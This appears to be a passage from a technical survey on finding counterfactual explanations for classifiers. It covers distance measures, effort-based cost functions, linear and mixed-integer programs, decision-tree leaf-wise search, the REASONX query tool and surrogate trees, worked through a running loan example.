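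Categorical features with more than two values have no natural distance between those values. Simple matching assigns a distance of 0 if the category stays the same and 1 if it changes. *CERTIFAI* (2019) adds this to a normalised L1 distance for the numerical features, weighting each part by its share of the features. The Gower distance similarly averages over all the features, using simple matching for categories and the change divided by the feature's range for numbers. It is the default for several search methods in *counterfactuals* (2023), an R package, though users can supply their own distance function.

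Under the Gower distance, a change from self-employed to employed is as large as a change from the lowest income in the data to the highest. If education is treated as a plain category, a change to a doctorate is just as large, whether from a high-school diploma or a master's degree. With one-hot encoding, which represents a category by several 0/1 variables, the size of a category change also depends arbitrarily on the norm. The change turns one variable off and another on, so L1 counts it as 2 and L∞ as 1.

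Some features are part number and part category. In a credit dataset that Russell uses as an example, "months since most recent delinquency" holds either a number of months or a code. The code −7 means that the condition was not met, for instance because there were no delinquencies, and −8 means that there were no usable records. A change from −7 to −8 means something different from a change from 7 months to 8, but a distance computed on the raw numbers counts them as equal. Russell therefore separates the months from the codes and gives each code its own 0/1 variable and its own weight in the distance.

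Pixel-by-pixel distances between images are a poor guide to how similar they look. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) therefore uses L1 and L2 alongside two other measures. One compares the structure of the images, and the other, LPIPS, is a learned distance that agrees better with human judgements of similarity.

### Distance as a stand-in for effort

If the applicant wants to know how to get a loan, the distance should reflect how hard each change would be for her. If she is checking her file for mistakes, it should reflect how likely each mistake is. Wachter and colleagues give this second purpose as a reason to use L1, which corresponds to independent errors that are usually small but occasionally large. The two purposes can require different distances. For example, it is easy to misplace a decimal point when recording someone's income, but very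 hard for that person to change their income by as much.

Most research on recourse, a person's ability to change a decision by altering features, is about effort. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, gives a simple case where norms measure effort badly. Two people each need to earn $700 more a month, but one earns $8,000 and the other $1,200. The two changes are the same size under every Lp norm, though the first person needs a raise of about 9 per cent and the second about 58 per cent.

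Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, measure changes in percentiles instead. If Q_j(x_j) is the share of the population at or below a person's value of feature j, their first cost function is the largest shift in any feature:

max over j of |Q_j(x'_j) − Q_j(x_j)|

This is an L∞ distance on percentiles, so if the minimum is 0.25, every way of flipping the decision moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. Ustun and colleagues used it to compare two credit models, one of which they had trained without anyone under 35. Among the young adults each model refused, the median minimum distance was 0.66 for that model and 0.14 for the one trained with young adults included, even though both models approved the same share of applicants.

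Their second cost function assigns a higher cost to the same percentile change when it occurs near the top of a feature's distribution. It sums log[(1 − Q_j(x_j)) / (1 − Q_j(x'_j))] over the features. (The paper prints the fraction inverted, which would give improvements a negative cost.) Moving from the 50th percentile to the 55th costs about 0.11, while moving from the 90th to the 95th costs about 0.69.

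Both functions treat a percentile as equally hard to gain in every feature unless an expert specifies otherwise. Beretta adds that absolute percentile shifts, like norms, are symmetric, so they treat a loss as being as hard as an equal gain, although in life losing is usually easier. The two functions also add up or compare changes as if each were a separate task. Someone who moves to a better job gets the higher salary along with it, so including both changes counts the same effort twice.

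A Mahalanobis distance can account for features that move together. It has the form (x' − x)ᵀA(x' − x), sometimes under a square root, where A is a matrix. The diagonal entries of A set how much changing each feature alone adds to the distance, and the other entries raise or lower the distance when two features change at once. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) uses a separate matrix for each person. The person answers a series of questions about which of two options they prefer, and each answer narrows down the matrices that could describe their preferences.

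Experiments with people can test whether this matches real preferences. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) report two in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, both about imaginary loan refusals. In a pilot, 20 people chose between pairs of contrastive instances. One instance was closer by L1 with min-max normalisation, and the other was closer when the researchers weighted the features by how hard they thought each was to change. Participants chose the weighted option only about 36 per cent of the time. One person would rather have switched from the private sector to a government job than borrowed less, but the weights treated borrowing less as the easier change.

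In the second study, Choudhury and colleagues estimated separate weights for each of 41 people from 25 choices, then tested the weights on new cases in a later session. This time participants preferred the option that was closer by their own weights in 80.2 per cent of cases. A weighted norm is therefore a reasonable model of what people prefer, provided the weights are their own. However, the sample came largely from student mailing lists and personal contacts, and participants only said what they would be willing to do; they didn't have to do it.

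Many of the people interviewed also had a limit for each feature, beyond which they rejected the option altogether. One said that a raise of more than 20 per cent would mean changing jobs. Whatever the weights, a weighted L1 distance increases by the same amount for the 21st per cent as for the 20th, so these limits have to be imposed as constraints.

Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) use both weights and limits in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*. Before the search starts, people mark the features they can't change, which sets the limits, and then rank or score the rest by difficulty, which sets the weights. Even with weights, the search sometimes recommended changes to the features that people least wanted to change, because a high weight doesn't rule a change out. Firm limits do rule changes out, but they more often left people with recommendations that were unrealistic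 or didn't flip the decision.

Beretta concludes that how hard a change is to make is too subjective to fix in a formula beforehand. He instead proposes an interactive tool, Feature Space Navigator, in which people change the features themselves and see how the classifier's decision responds. The tool has no built-in measure of which changes are small, so users have to judge that themselves and find an input that flips the decision.

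## Linear objectives and linear classifiers

The difficulty of finding the nearest contrastive instance depends on the form of the distance and of the classifier. The problem is easiest when both are linear, because a computer can then quickly find the exact minimum and prove that nothing is closer. L1 and L∞ distances are not linear, but a small reformulation makes them linear.

### Linear programs

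A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimising a linear function subject to linear constraints. A linear function multiplies each variable by a fixed number and adds up the results. A linear constraint compares such a sum with a fixed number, as in x1 + x2 ≥ 5. Neither can contain squares, absolute values or products of variables.

For example, take the lender who accepts an application when income plus savings is at least 5, in units of £10,000. The lowest savings with which it would accept someone with an income of £20,000 is the solution of

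minimise x2
subject to x1 + x2 ≥ 5 and x1 = 2

The optimum is x2 = 3. If we add the constraint x2 ≤ 2.5, no point satisfies all the constraints, so the program is infeasible. If we instead drop x1 = 2 and put no limit on income or debt, the program is unbounded, because a high enough income can make up for any amount of debt and x2 can fall without limit. Every LP has one of these three outcomes, as long as its constraints use only ≤, ≥ or =. A distance cannot fall below zero, so an LP that minimises one either has an optimum or is infeasible.

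The points that satisfy the constraints form a region with flat sides. If the region has corners and the LP has an optimum, then at least one corner is optimal. This is because any optimal point that is not a corner lies on a line along which we can move a little in both directions without leaving the region. The objective changes at a constant rate along this line, so if it rose in one direction it would fall in the other, and the point would not be optimal. The objective must therefore be constant along the line, and we can move along it until another constraint stops us. Repeating this takes us to a corner. The argument fails for a region without corners, such as the half-plane above x1 + x2 = 5, because we could move along its edge forever.

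The simplex method, the classic way to solve an LP, moves from corner to corner along the edges of the region for as long as the objective improves. Other methods have better guarantees. Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method showed that the time needed to solve an LP grows at most polynomially with its size, which includes the number of digits in its coefficients (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes two results that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026. The first is an algorithm for which the number of arithmetic steps no longer depends on the number of digits. The second is that some regions have corners so far apart that every path between them along the edges is long. Huiberts expects the second result to matter little in practice, since the smallest such region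 has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions and real simplex solvers do more than move along edges.

### Making a distance linear

The absolute change in a feature, |x'_i − x_i|, is the larger of two linear expressions, x'_i − x_i and x_i − x'_i. To minimise L1 distance, we give each feature a slack variable t_i and require it to be at least as large as both:

minimise Σ t_i
subject to x'_i − x_i ≤ t_i and x_i − x'_i ≤ t_i for every feature i

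These constraints stop t_i from being too small, but not from being too large. If savings rise by 1, t_i could be 1 or 50. The objective takes care of this. It is the sum of the slack variables, and nothing else in the program depends on them, so whenever t_i is larger than the true change, lowering it gives a better solution. At the minimum, each t_i therefore equals the change in its feature. (The trick works only for minimising: a solver that tried to maximise the distance could raise t_i without limit.)

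L∞ distance needs only one slack variable, s, which all the features share:

minimise s
subject to x'_i − x_i ≤ s and x_i − x'_i ≤ s for every feature i

Here s must be at least as large as every change, so minimising s makes it equal to the largest change. State and colleagues use both rewritings in REASONX, their tool for querying decision trees. Weighting the changes keeps the objective linear, because the weights are fixed numbers. For instance, to scale each change by its feature's median absolute deviation, we minimise Σ t_i/MAD_i.

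L2 distance can't be expressed in the same way with a finite set of linear constraints, because the points within a given L2 distance form a ball, which has no flat sides. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2019) instead minimises the squared distance, which is smallest at the same point. Half the squared distance, without its constant term, is ½x'·x' − x·x'. This is a quadratic function of x', so minimising it under linear constraints is a quadratic program. The program is convex, so solvers still find the exact minimum reliably, but the nearest point no longer has to be at a corner.

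### Solving the loan example by hand

The first applicant is at (2, 2), and the lender accepts when income plus savings is at least 5. Under L1 distance, the complete LP is

minimise t1 + t2
subject to
x'1 − 2 ≤ t1
2 − x'1 ≤ t1
x'2 − 2 ≤ t2
2 − x'2 ≤ t2
x'1 + x'2 ≥ 5

The set of accepted applications has no corners, but adding the slack variables gives the LP a region that does. It has four variables, so at least four of the five constraints must hold as equalities at a corner. We can find every corner by leaving out one constraint at a time and solving the other four as equations:

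| Constraint left out | x'1, x'2 | t1, t2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x'1 + x'2 ≥ 5 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | Refused |
| x'1 − 2 ≤ t1 | 3, 2 | −1, 0 | Breaks the constraint left out |
| 2 − x'1 ≤ t1 | 3, 2 | 1, 0 | Corner, distance 1 |
| x'2 − 2 ≤ t2 | 2, 3 | 0, −1 | Breaks the constraint left out |
| 2 − x'2 ≤ t2 | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | Corner, distance 1 |

The region has two corners, both at distance 1, so the minimum distance is 1.

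We can also prove this without looking at corners. Adding the first and third constraints gives x'1 + x'2 − 4 ≤ t1 + t2. The lender requires x'1 + x'2 ≥ 5, so the left side is at least 1, and no accepted application can be closer than 1. Every LP with an optimum has a short proof of this kind, in which we multiply the constraints by suitable numbers and add them. Solvers find the multipliers by solving a second LP, called the dual. Anyone can then check the proof with arithmetic, without trusting the solver.

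Linearity also lets us describe all the answers at once. We add the equation t1 + t2 = 1 to the constraints and eliminate the slack variables, which leaves

x'1 + x'2 = 5 and 2 ≤ x'1 ≤ 3

This is the whole segment of tied answers, whereas a simplex solver would return only one end of it. State and colleagues designed their tool to return the constraints themselves, which a user can combine with new ones. If the applicant adds that she can save at most another £4,000, so that x'2 ≤ 2.4, the answer narrows to the part of the segment with x'1 between 2.6 and 3.

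For L∞, we replace both slack variables with s. Adding the same two constraints now gives 1 ≤ 2s, so s is at least 0.5. At s = 0.5, each feature can rise by at most 0.5, and both must rise by that much for their sum to reach 5, so the only solution is (2.5, 2.5).

### Which classifiers give linear constraints

A classifier fits into an LP if its decision comes down to whether a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold. Artelt and Hammer list several common models of this kind, including support vector machines, perceptrons and logistic regression. Logistic regression may look like an exception, because it calculates a probability from a curved function:

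p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The probability p is not linear in x, but it always rises with w·x + b, so requiring p ≥ 0.5 is the same as imposing the linear constraint w·x + b ≥ 0. A stricter lender who requires p ≥ 0.8 also gets a linear constraint, w·x + b ≥ log 4, or about 1.39.

A linear model with several classes computes a weighted sum for each class, and making the target class score highest takes one linear constraint for each other class. If any class other than the original will do, we can solve a separate LP for each class that might overtake it and keep the solution closest to the original input. The same method works for linear models that predict a number, where keeping the prediction within ε of a target takes two linear constraints, an upper bound and a lower bound.

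Other simple classifiers can produce non-linear constraints. Gaussian naive Bayes, for example, models each feature in each class with a bell curve. If the curves for two classes have different widths, the boundary between the classes is curved, and the constraint contains squares of the features. Artelt and Hammer show that the resulting problem is generally not convex, although they can still solve it exactly for two classes. They leave out non-linear transformations of the inputs, such as replacing income with its logarithm, because these usually make the problem non-convex.

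### Categories and whole numbers

So far every feature has been a number that can take any value. Suppose the lender who accepts when 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 7 also asks about employment. It now adds 3 points for a permanent contract and none for temporary work or self-employment. One-hot encoding represents the answer with three variables, e_temp, e_perm and e_self, and the lender accepts when

2·x1 + x2 + 3·e_perm ≥ 7

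Each of the new variables must be 0 or 1, and e_temp + e_perm + e_self = 1. The applicant at (2, 2) has a temporary job, so e_temp = 1 and her score is 6. Without the sum-to-one constraint, a solver could set e_perm to 1 and leave e_temp at 1. This would put her in two categories and count as only half the change of a real switch.

State and colleagues give each one-hot variable a weight of 0.5 under L1 distance, which would otherwise count a change of category twice. The change then adds 1 to the distance. This is also the most that any numerical feature can add, because their tool first divides each numerical feature by its range. Under L∞, which never counts the change twice, they use a weight of 1.

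To keep the arithmetic simple, we can leave income and savings in units of £10,000. The objective is then

minimise t1 + t2 + 0.5·[(1 − e_temp) + e_perm + e_self]

The one-hot variables don't need slack variables. A variable that starts at 1 can only fall and one that starts at 0 can only rise, so we know the sign of each change in advance.

Requiring some variables to be whole numbers turns the LP into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). If we drop that requirement and let the one-hot variables take any value from 0 to 1, the solver sets e_perm to 1/3 and e_temp to 2/3. The score is then exactly 7, at a distance of only 1/3, but this solution is impossible because an applicant either has a permanent contract or doesn't. Rounding doesn't help. Rounding e_perm down to 0 leaves the applicant at 6 points, and the lender refuses her. Rounding it up to 1 gets her the loan at a distance of 1,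 but changing her income instead of her contract would have been better, since £5,000 more would have been enough at a distance of 0.5.

The fraction appears because of the lender's threshold. Without it, the sum-to-one constraint and the limits of 0 and 1 describe a triangle whose corners are the three types of employment, so the LP would have a whole-number solution. The acceptance constraint cuts through the triangle and creates new corners where the variables are fractions.

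Solvers handle this with branch and bound. They first solve the continuous relaxation, which is the LP without the whole-number requirement. Its minimum, here 1/3, is a lower bound on the true distance, because dropping a requirement can't move the nearest solution farther away. They then split the problem on a variable that came out as a fraction, here e_perm. With e_perm = 0, the LP has a minimum of 0.5, reached by raising income to £25,000. With e_perm = 1, the distance is at least 1. The solution in the first branch meets the whole-number requirement and is closer than any in the second, so the minimum distance is 0.5.

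Each split creates two problems, and 30 yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations. Branch and bound usually rules out most of them in large groups, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every MILP. Solving MILPs is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a huge class of other difficult problems and prove that P = NP. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that whether P = NP was still an open question in November 2026.

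NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though. Fortnow (2025), in *AI and Intro Theory*, includes mixed-integer programming among the hard problems that good tools can now often solve or closely approximate in practice. According to Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, how closely the relaxation approximates the original problem is often a better guide to difficulty than the number of variables. A solver that runs to completion is guaranteed to find a valid and optimal contrastive instance whenever one exists (*CONFEX*, 2025).

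One benefit of linearity is partly lost, because the nearest contrastive instances may now be separate points with no allowed points between them, and no single set of linear constraints describes them. State and colleagues therefore return one best choice of categories and hold it fixed. Their example asks for two 0/1 variables that differ as little as possible. The tool returns the solution in which both are 0, which is correct but incomplete because it omits the equally good solution in which both are 1.

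### Features that hold a number or a code

In 2019, Russell wrote a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) for linear classifiers and credit data. Ustun and colleagues published an integer program for linear classifiers at about the same time, but it did not cover features that can hold either a number or a code, such as "months since most recent delinquency". That feature comes from data that FICO, a credit-scoring company, released for a competition on explaining credit decisions. Its codes are −7 (no delinquencies, for instance), −8 (no usable records) and −9 (no credit bureau record).

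Alongside the number c and a 0/1 indicator for each code, Russell's program has one more indicator, d_n, which equals 1 when the feature holds a number. When it holds a code, c takes a fixed value F:

| Record | c | d₇ | d₈ | d₉ | d_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Code −7 | F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code −8 | F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code −9 | F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A solver that was free to set these columns separately could combine "no delinquencies" with "3 months since the last delinquency". Russell rules this out with a set of linear constraints that he calls the mixed polytope. If the number can range from L to U, they are

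d₇ + d₈ + d₉ + d_n = 1
c = F − l + u
0 ≤ l ≤ (F − L)·d_n
0 ≤ u ≤ (U − F)·d_n

Here l is how far c is below F and u is how far it is above. (The paper prints the first bracket as L − F, which would make the upper limit on l negative.) Suppose months run from 0 to 80 and F is 3. If d_n = 1, then l can be up to 3 and u up to 77, so c can be anything from 0 to 80. If d_n = 0, both must be 0 and c stays at 3. As with the triangle of job types, every corner of this region is a valid record, but the classifier's threshold cuts through the region, so the indicators must still be restricted to whole numbers.

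The choice of F affects the distance. If the person's record holds a number, Russell sets F to that number, so switching to a code doesn't also count as a change in months. If it holds a code, he sets F to the median of the recorded numbers, so switching to a number leads to a typical value without adding further distance. The classifier's constants must be adjusted to match so that its decisions stay the same.

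For the L1 distance, Russell uses two slack variables for each number, g for a decrease and h for an increase. With x_i as the current number, or F if the record holds a code, the program is

minimise Σ w_i(g_i + h_i) + the cost of any changed codes
subject to
a·c + a'·d + b ≤ 0
c_i = x_i + h_i − g_i, with g_i ≥ 0 and h_i ≥ 0
the mixed polytope for every feature
every indicator equal to 0 or 1

The first constraint requires the classifier's score, with weights a for the numbers and a' for the codes, to be 0 or less, which is the target class. Since c = x + h − g, the numbers affect the score through the signed change h − g. The paper prints g + h in this constraint, which would make a fall in income affect the score the same way as a rise. g + h belongs only in the objective, where the direction of a change doesn't matter. The constraint has to be an inequality because switching a code can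 move the score past the boundary without landing on it. In the loan example, a permanent contract takes the applicant from 6 points to 9 when she needs only 7.

Changing a record's value to a code adds that code's weight to the objective, and changing a code to a number adds the weight of the original code.

### Several explanations for one decision

Since random restarts are little help with a linear classifier, Russell gets a variety of explanations by solving the program repeatedly and forbidding some of the changes he has already used:

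- If an explanation moved a feature to a new code, later ones can't use that code, but they can use the feature's other codes.
- If it moved a feature from a code to a number, later ones can't do so.
- If it changed one number to another, that number must keep its original value, but the feature can still move to a code.

He adds these constraints one at a time and immediately removes any that make the program infeasible. The process stops when it produces the same explanation twice in a row.

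For the lender that awards points for a permanent contract, the first explanation is £5,000 more income. With income fixed, £10,000 more in savings and a switch to a permanent contract are each at distance 1, so the solver returns one of them and then the other. Forbidding the second of these too would leave no way to get the loan, so the process removes the last constraint, finds the same explanation again and stops. The applicant gets three options, each requiring a single change.

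Russell tried the method on the same five law students as Wachter and colleagues, using logistic regression instead of a neural network. He treated race as a mixed feature with 0 as its only number and 1 as its only code, which ruled out impossible values such as 0.9 and avoided separate runs for each race. The method gave three explanations for the first student, who is white and was predicted to be above average. The prediction would have been below average if her entrance exam score had been 33.9 instead of 39, if her grade-point average had been 2.5 instead of 3.1, or if she had been black.

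The last of these is direct evidence that the classifier uses race. None of the clamped answers that Wachter and colleagues reported for white students had changed race. Only 6 per cent of the students in the data are black, so changing white to black adds a lot to the distance and is unlikely to be part of the nearest answer. Russell got this explanation only after ruling out closer ones. The fifth student, also white, got a single explanation, a higher exam score, so even a list of alternatives doesn't always expose the bias.

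The FICO data has 23 features, which become 56 after the mixed encoding. Russell estimates that a brute-force search over every combination of codes would take about 4 million runs. He trained a logistic regression to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Changing only the external risk estimate, from −9 to 72, would have flipped one person's prediction from "bad" to "good". The −9 means the number was missing, so the applicant could ask for someone to fill it in.

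The classifier's weights would have given a different impression. The weight for a missing risk estimate is positive, which seems to suggest that a missing estimate helps, but a typical estimate helps much more. Unlike a list of weights, the contrastive instance makes this comparison explicit.

Other explanations are harder to use. One applicant's record showed a delinquency a month earlier and 0 months since her last credit inquiry, while the nearest "good" record had no delinquency and 24 months since the last inquiry. She can wait 24 months without an inquiry, but she can't undo the delinquency. A later explanation on her list changes only her average account age, from 78 months to 298, yet it comes after several that change two or three features. This is because the list is ordered by weighted L1 distance, and one very large change can count for more than three modest ones. The explanations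 near the end of such lists are unwieldy, and the last one for a similar applicant changes 13 features. Russell recommends cutting the lists short before showing them to consumers.

The mixed polytope restricts each feature to valid values, but it doesn't ensure that the features are consistent with one another. Another explanation for the same applicant gives her 33 satisfactory credit accounts, while two other features have the code for no bureau record. Each value is valid for its feature, but a person with no bureau record wouldn't have 33 accounts on it. Ruling out such combinations would require additional constraints that link the features.

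## Decision trees: one linear program for each leaf

A decision tree puts an input's features through a series of tests. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the decision. The inputs that reach any single leaf form a region that one linear program (LP) can search, but all the inputs in the target class together usually don't. To find the nearest contrastive instance, we can therefore solve one LP for each leaf of the target class and keep the solution closest to the original input.

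### The constraints along a path

Suppose a lender's tree accepts anyone with savings of at least £35,000. It also accepts people with less than that if their income and their savings are both at least £30,000. In units of £10,000, with x1 for income and x2 for savings, the tree has four leaves:

| Leaf | Constraints on the path | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | x2 ≥ 3.5 | Accept |
| B | x2 < 3.5, x1 < 3 | Refuse |
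| C | x2 < 3.5, x1 ≥ 3, x2 ≥ 3 | Accept |
| D | x2 < 3.5, x1 ≥ 3, x2 < 3 | Refuse |

Every application satisfies the constraints of exactly one leaf. The applicant at (2, 2) is in leaf B.

A single LP can't cover both leaf A and leaf C, because an LP's feasible region always contains the midpoint of any two of its points. The lender accepts applications at (2, 3.5) and (3, 3) but refuses the one halfway between them, (2.5, 3.25). Solving one LP for each leaf gives (2, 3.5) as the nearest point in leaf A, at an L1 distance of 1.5, and (3, 3) as the nearest in leaf C, at a distance of 2. The minimal contrastive explanation under L1 is therefore £15,000 more in savings.

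Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, state as a theorem that we can find the closest accepted input by finding the nearest point in each accepting leaf and keeping the closest of these. Any accepted input lies in some accepting leaf, so it can't be closer to the original input than the nearest point of that leaf. We could also put the whole tree into one mixed-integer linear program, with a 0/1 variable for each accepting leaf. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that the two approaches give the same result.

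If every test concerns a single feature, as here, the leaves are boxes and we don't even need a solver. Let l_j and u_j be the lowest and highest values of feature j that a leaf allows. The nearest value is

- l_j if x_j is below l_j
- u_j if x_j is above u_j
- x_j itself otherwise.

Leaf C allows incomes of 3 or more and savings from 3 to 3.5. Both of the applicant's values are too low, so each moves up to 3. The rule works because each limit involves only one feature, and L1 and squared L2 distance are both sums with a separate term for each feature.

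Within a leaf, the nearest point is therefore the same under L1 and L2. The best leaf can differ, though Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada say that the answer for the whole tree is the same too. The L2 distance is 1.5 to leaf A and √2, or about 1.41, to leaf C, so under L2 the explanation becomes £10,000 more of both income and savings.

Oblique trees test weighted sums of features, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 5. The original lender, who accepts whenever that test succeeds, has an oblique tree with one test and two leaves. We can no longer choose each feature's value separately within a leaf, so we need a linear program for L1 distance or a quadratic program for L2. One-hot categories make either one a mixed-integer problem, whereas with single-feature tests we can try each category in turn.

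In Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's experiments on six datasets, computing an explanation took less than a second on average. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, explaining an oblique tree's decision took about 40 milliseconds under squared L2 distance and 580 under L1. They also tried picking the nearest real case that the tree put in the target class. For the digits, the squared distance from the input to that case averaged 53.5, compared with 0.63 for the exact answer. On a credit dataset, no real case was available when just 7 per cent of the features were held fixed.

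Fixing a feature only adds a constraint to each leaf's problem, so trying several restrictions in a row is easy. One of their examples uses an oblique tree that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. The query instance is an unmarried 25-year-old American machine operator who left school after 11th grade. The nearest contrastive instance changes his race, moves his native country to Peru and gives him a capital loss of $1. With race, sex and native country fixed, he instead gets a vocational degree, a spouse in the armed forces and a 39-hour week. With education, marital status and family relationship fixed as well, he joins the armed forces.

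### Queries over sets of constraints

State and colleagues built REASONX on the same idea, but a user can ask it for more than the nearest point. Its basic object is a set of alternatives, each a list of linear constraints that must all hold. A tree fits this format directly, with one list for each leaf. Every operator produces another such set, so a user can feed the result of one query into the next.

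The running example in their paper is the original lender, who accepts when x1 + x2 ≥ 5. The applicant is at (2, 2) and can't change her income. We write x for her application and x' for the contrastive instance. The operators are:

- **inst(x, T, c, p)** collects the constraints of every leaf where tree T predicts class c with a confidence of at least p. Confidence is the tree's estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right in that leaf. For the refused application, inst gives x1 + x2 < 5. For the contrastive instance, which the lender must accept, it gives x'1 + x'2 ≥ 5.
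- **{U}** adds the user's own constraints. Here they are x1 = 2, x2 = 2 and x'1 = x1, the last of which makes income immutable.
- **cross** takes one list from each set and joins them, in every possible combination. In the example each set has only one list, so there is one combination.
- **sat** removes the combinations that no point can satisfy.
- **π**, the projection, keeps only the variables that the user wants to see and works out what the constraints imply for them.
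- **inf(E, f)** finds the greatest lower bound of a linear function f for each list in the set E, and adds the condition that f equals it.
- **relax** replaces a strict constraint such as a·x < b with a·x ≤ b − ε, where ε is a very small number, so that a minimum exists.

For the lender's four-leaf tree, cross would produce four combinations, because the query instance could be in leaf B or D and the contrastive instance in A or C. The applicant's values contradict leaf D, so sat would keep only the two combinations with B, one for each accepting leaf.

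Without any minimising, projecting the running example onto x' gives x'1 = 2 and x'2 ≥ 3. This is already a contrastive explanation. It tells the applicant that, at her present income, any savings of £30,000 or more would get her the loan. A minimal one takes the full query:

π_x'(inf(relax(sat(cross(inst(x, T, refuse, 0.95), inst(x', T, accept, 0.95), {U}))), d(x, x')))

We evaluate it from the inside out:

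1. The three sets join into one list: x1 + x2 < 5, x'1 + x'2 ≥ 5, x1 = 2, x2 = 2 and x'1 = x1.
2. Some point satisfies this list, so sat keeps it.
3. The first constraint becomes x1 + x2 ≤ 5 − ε. This makes no difference, because the applicant's sum is 4.
4. Income can't change and x'2 is at least 3, so the L1 distance is x'2 − 2. Its lowest value is 1, and inf adds the condition x'2 − 2 = 1.
5. Projecting onto x' leaves x'1 = 2 and x'2 = 3.

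The minimal contrastive instance is (2, 3), at distance 1.

A dedicated search program would find this point just as well, but the query language is more useful for unusual questions. Suppose the lender retrains its tree and now requires a sum of 6, and the applicant wants an explanation that holds under both versions. We add another inst term, which requires the new tree to accept x' as well, and the answer changes from x'2 ≥ 3 to x'2 ≥ 4. The nearest point that both trees accept is then (2, 4), at twice the distance.

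State and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset of personal incomes, with two trees trained on different halves of the data. For a 61-year-old man, the nearest contrastive instance for one tree had a capital gain of $5,095.51. The other tree's threshold was $5,119, so the same change would not have altered its prediction.

### One optimum per leaf

The inf operator minimises the distance separately in each list, so REASONX returns one optimum for each leaf that the query allows. It doesn't compare them. In a synthetic example, State and colleagues trained a tree on two features and asked about an input at (1100, 661). They required the two features of the contrastive instance to be equal. Two leaves of the target class contain such points, and the tool returned the nearest in each:

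| Contrastive instance | L1 distance after scaling |
|---|---|
| (−55.5, −55.5) | 0.8937 |
| (1004, 1004) | 0.1849 |

Only (1004, 1004) is the minimum for the whole tree. The user has to compare the two values by hand or with a line of code.

State and colleagues present this as extra flexibility. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada likewise suggest showing people the optimum for every leaf, sorted by distance, and expect the options to differ markedly because the leaves are usually far apart. This works well for the lender's four-leaf tree, where the applicant can choose between saving £15,000 more and adding £10,000 to both her income and her savings.

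Solving one linear program for each leaf doesn't always give different kinds of change. The first tree in the Adult example has two optima for the 61-year-old man, one with a capital gain of $5,095.51 and the other with $7,055.51. Everything else about him stays the same in both. The second is a larger version of the same change, and it is listed only because the tree has two leaves there.

REASONX can also leave out some of the optima within a leaf, because it returns only one best assignment of the whole-number features. Listing all the best assignments could take exponentially long. Suppose a leaf accepts anyone who isn't in temporary work. For an applicant with a temporary job, a permanent contract and self-employment are equally close, but REASONX would return only one of them. If she would much prefer self-employment, she might never learn that it would also get her accepted.

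The paper's example contains a slip. Two 0/1 variables, x and y, must differ as little as possible, and the tool minimises z, a bound on |x − y|. The paper gives the missed solution as x = y = 1 with z = 1, but z should be 0.

### Surrogate trees

Most classifiers aren't trees, but we can still use the method on a classifier such as a neural network by fitting a tree to the network's decisions instead of to the true outcomes. This tree is called a surrogate model, and its fidelity is how often it agrees with the network. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018) trained such a tree to recognise the foil class, found the leaf of that class closest to the input's own leaf, and built the explanation from the tests that lead only to the foil leaf.

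A surrogate can be global, covering all inputs, or local, covering only inputs like the one in question. For their local surrogates, State and colleagues generated 10,000 inputs around each query instance, varying continuous features by up to one standard deviation and keeping all categories and ordered levels fixed. Because categories never change in this data, a tree trained on it can't produce an explanation that changes one.

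With any surrogate, the nearest contrastive instance lies on the surrogate's boundary, so even a small error in the boundary's position can make the answer wrong. Suppose the original lender's rule, x1 + x2 ≥ 5, is hidden, and a surrogate accepts anyone with an income of at least 2.8. For the applicant at (2, 2), the surrogate's nearest contrastive instance is (2.8, 2), at distance 0.8. The real lender refuses that application because the sum is only 4.8, and the nearest application it accepts is at distance 1. If the surrogate's threshold were 3.4 instead, its answer would be valid, but the income would be £4,000 higher than she needs.

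High overall fidelity doesn't rule this out, since most of the inputs on which the two models agree may be far from the boundary. Local surrogates can also have this problem, because the generated inputs may not capture the real boundary around the query instance (*Beyond Linear Surrogates*, 2025).

Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, explain the output of planning software rather than a classifier. A resident might ask why a plan puts no health centre in her district, and the explanation might be that it would have put one there if the population were 10 per cent higher. Checking whether a given change would alter the plan is feasible, but finding the smallest such change exactly is too slow for realistic problems. Goerigk and colleagues therefore train a tree to predict which changes work, solve one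 optimization problem for each promising leaf, and check the results against the real planning problem. In early tests, some of the points failed the check because they were too close to the boundary.

They address this by testing more points around each result, then searching along straight lines. If a point fails, they move it slightly along the line through the original input. If it passes, they move it back towards the original input as long as it still passes. In the loan example, sliding (2.8, 2) outwards would reach (3, 2), which the lender accepts. The search finds only the best point on the lines it tries, so a closer point may exist elsewhere.

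REASONX can check a single contrastive instance by running the original classifier on it once. If the answer is a region, the tool samples 10,000 points from it and reports how many the classifier puts in the target class. In one example from the Adult dataset, the classifier put 99.8 per cent of the sampled points in the target class. The sampling is uniform, so it gives unlikely combinations of features as much weight as common ones.

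### Results on credit data

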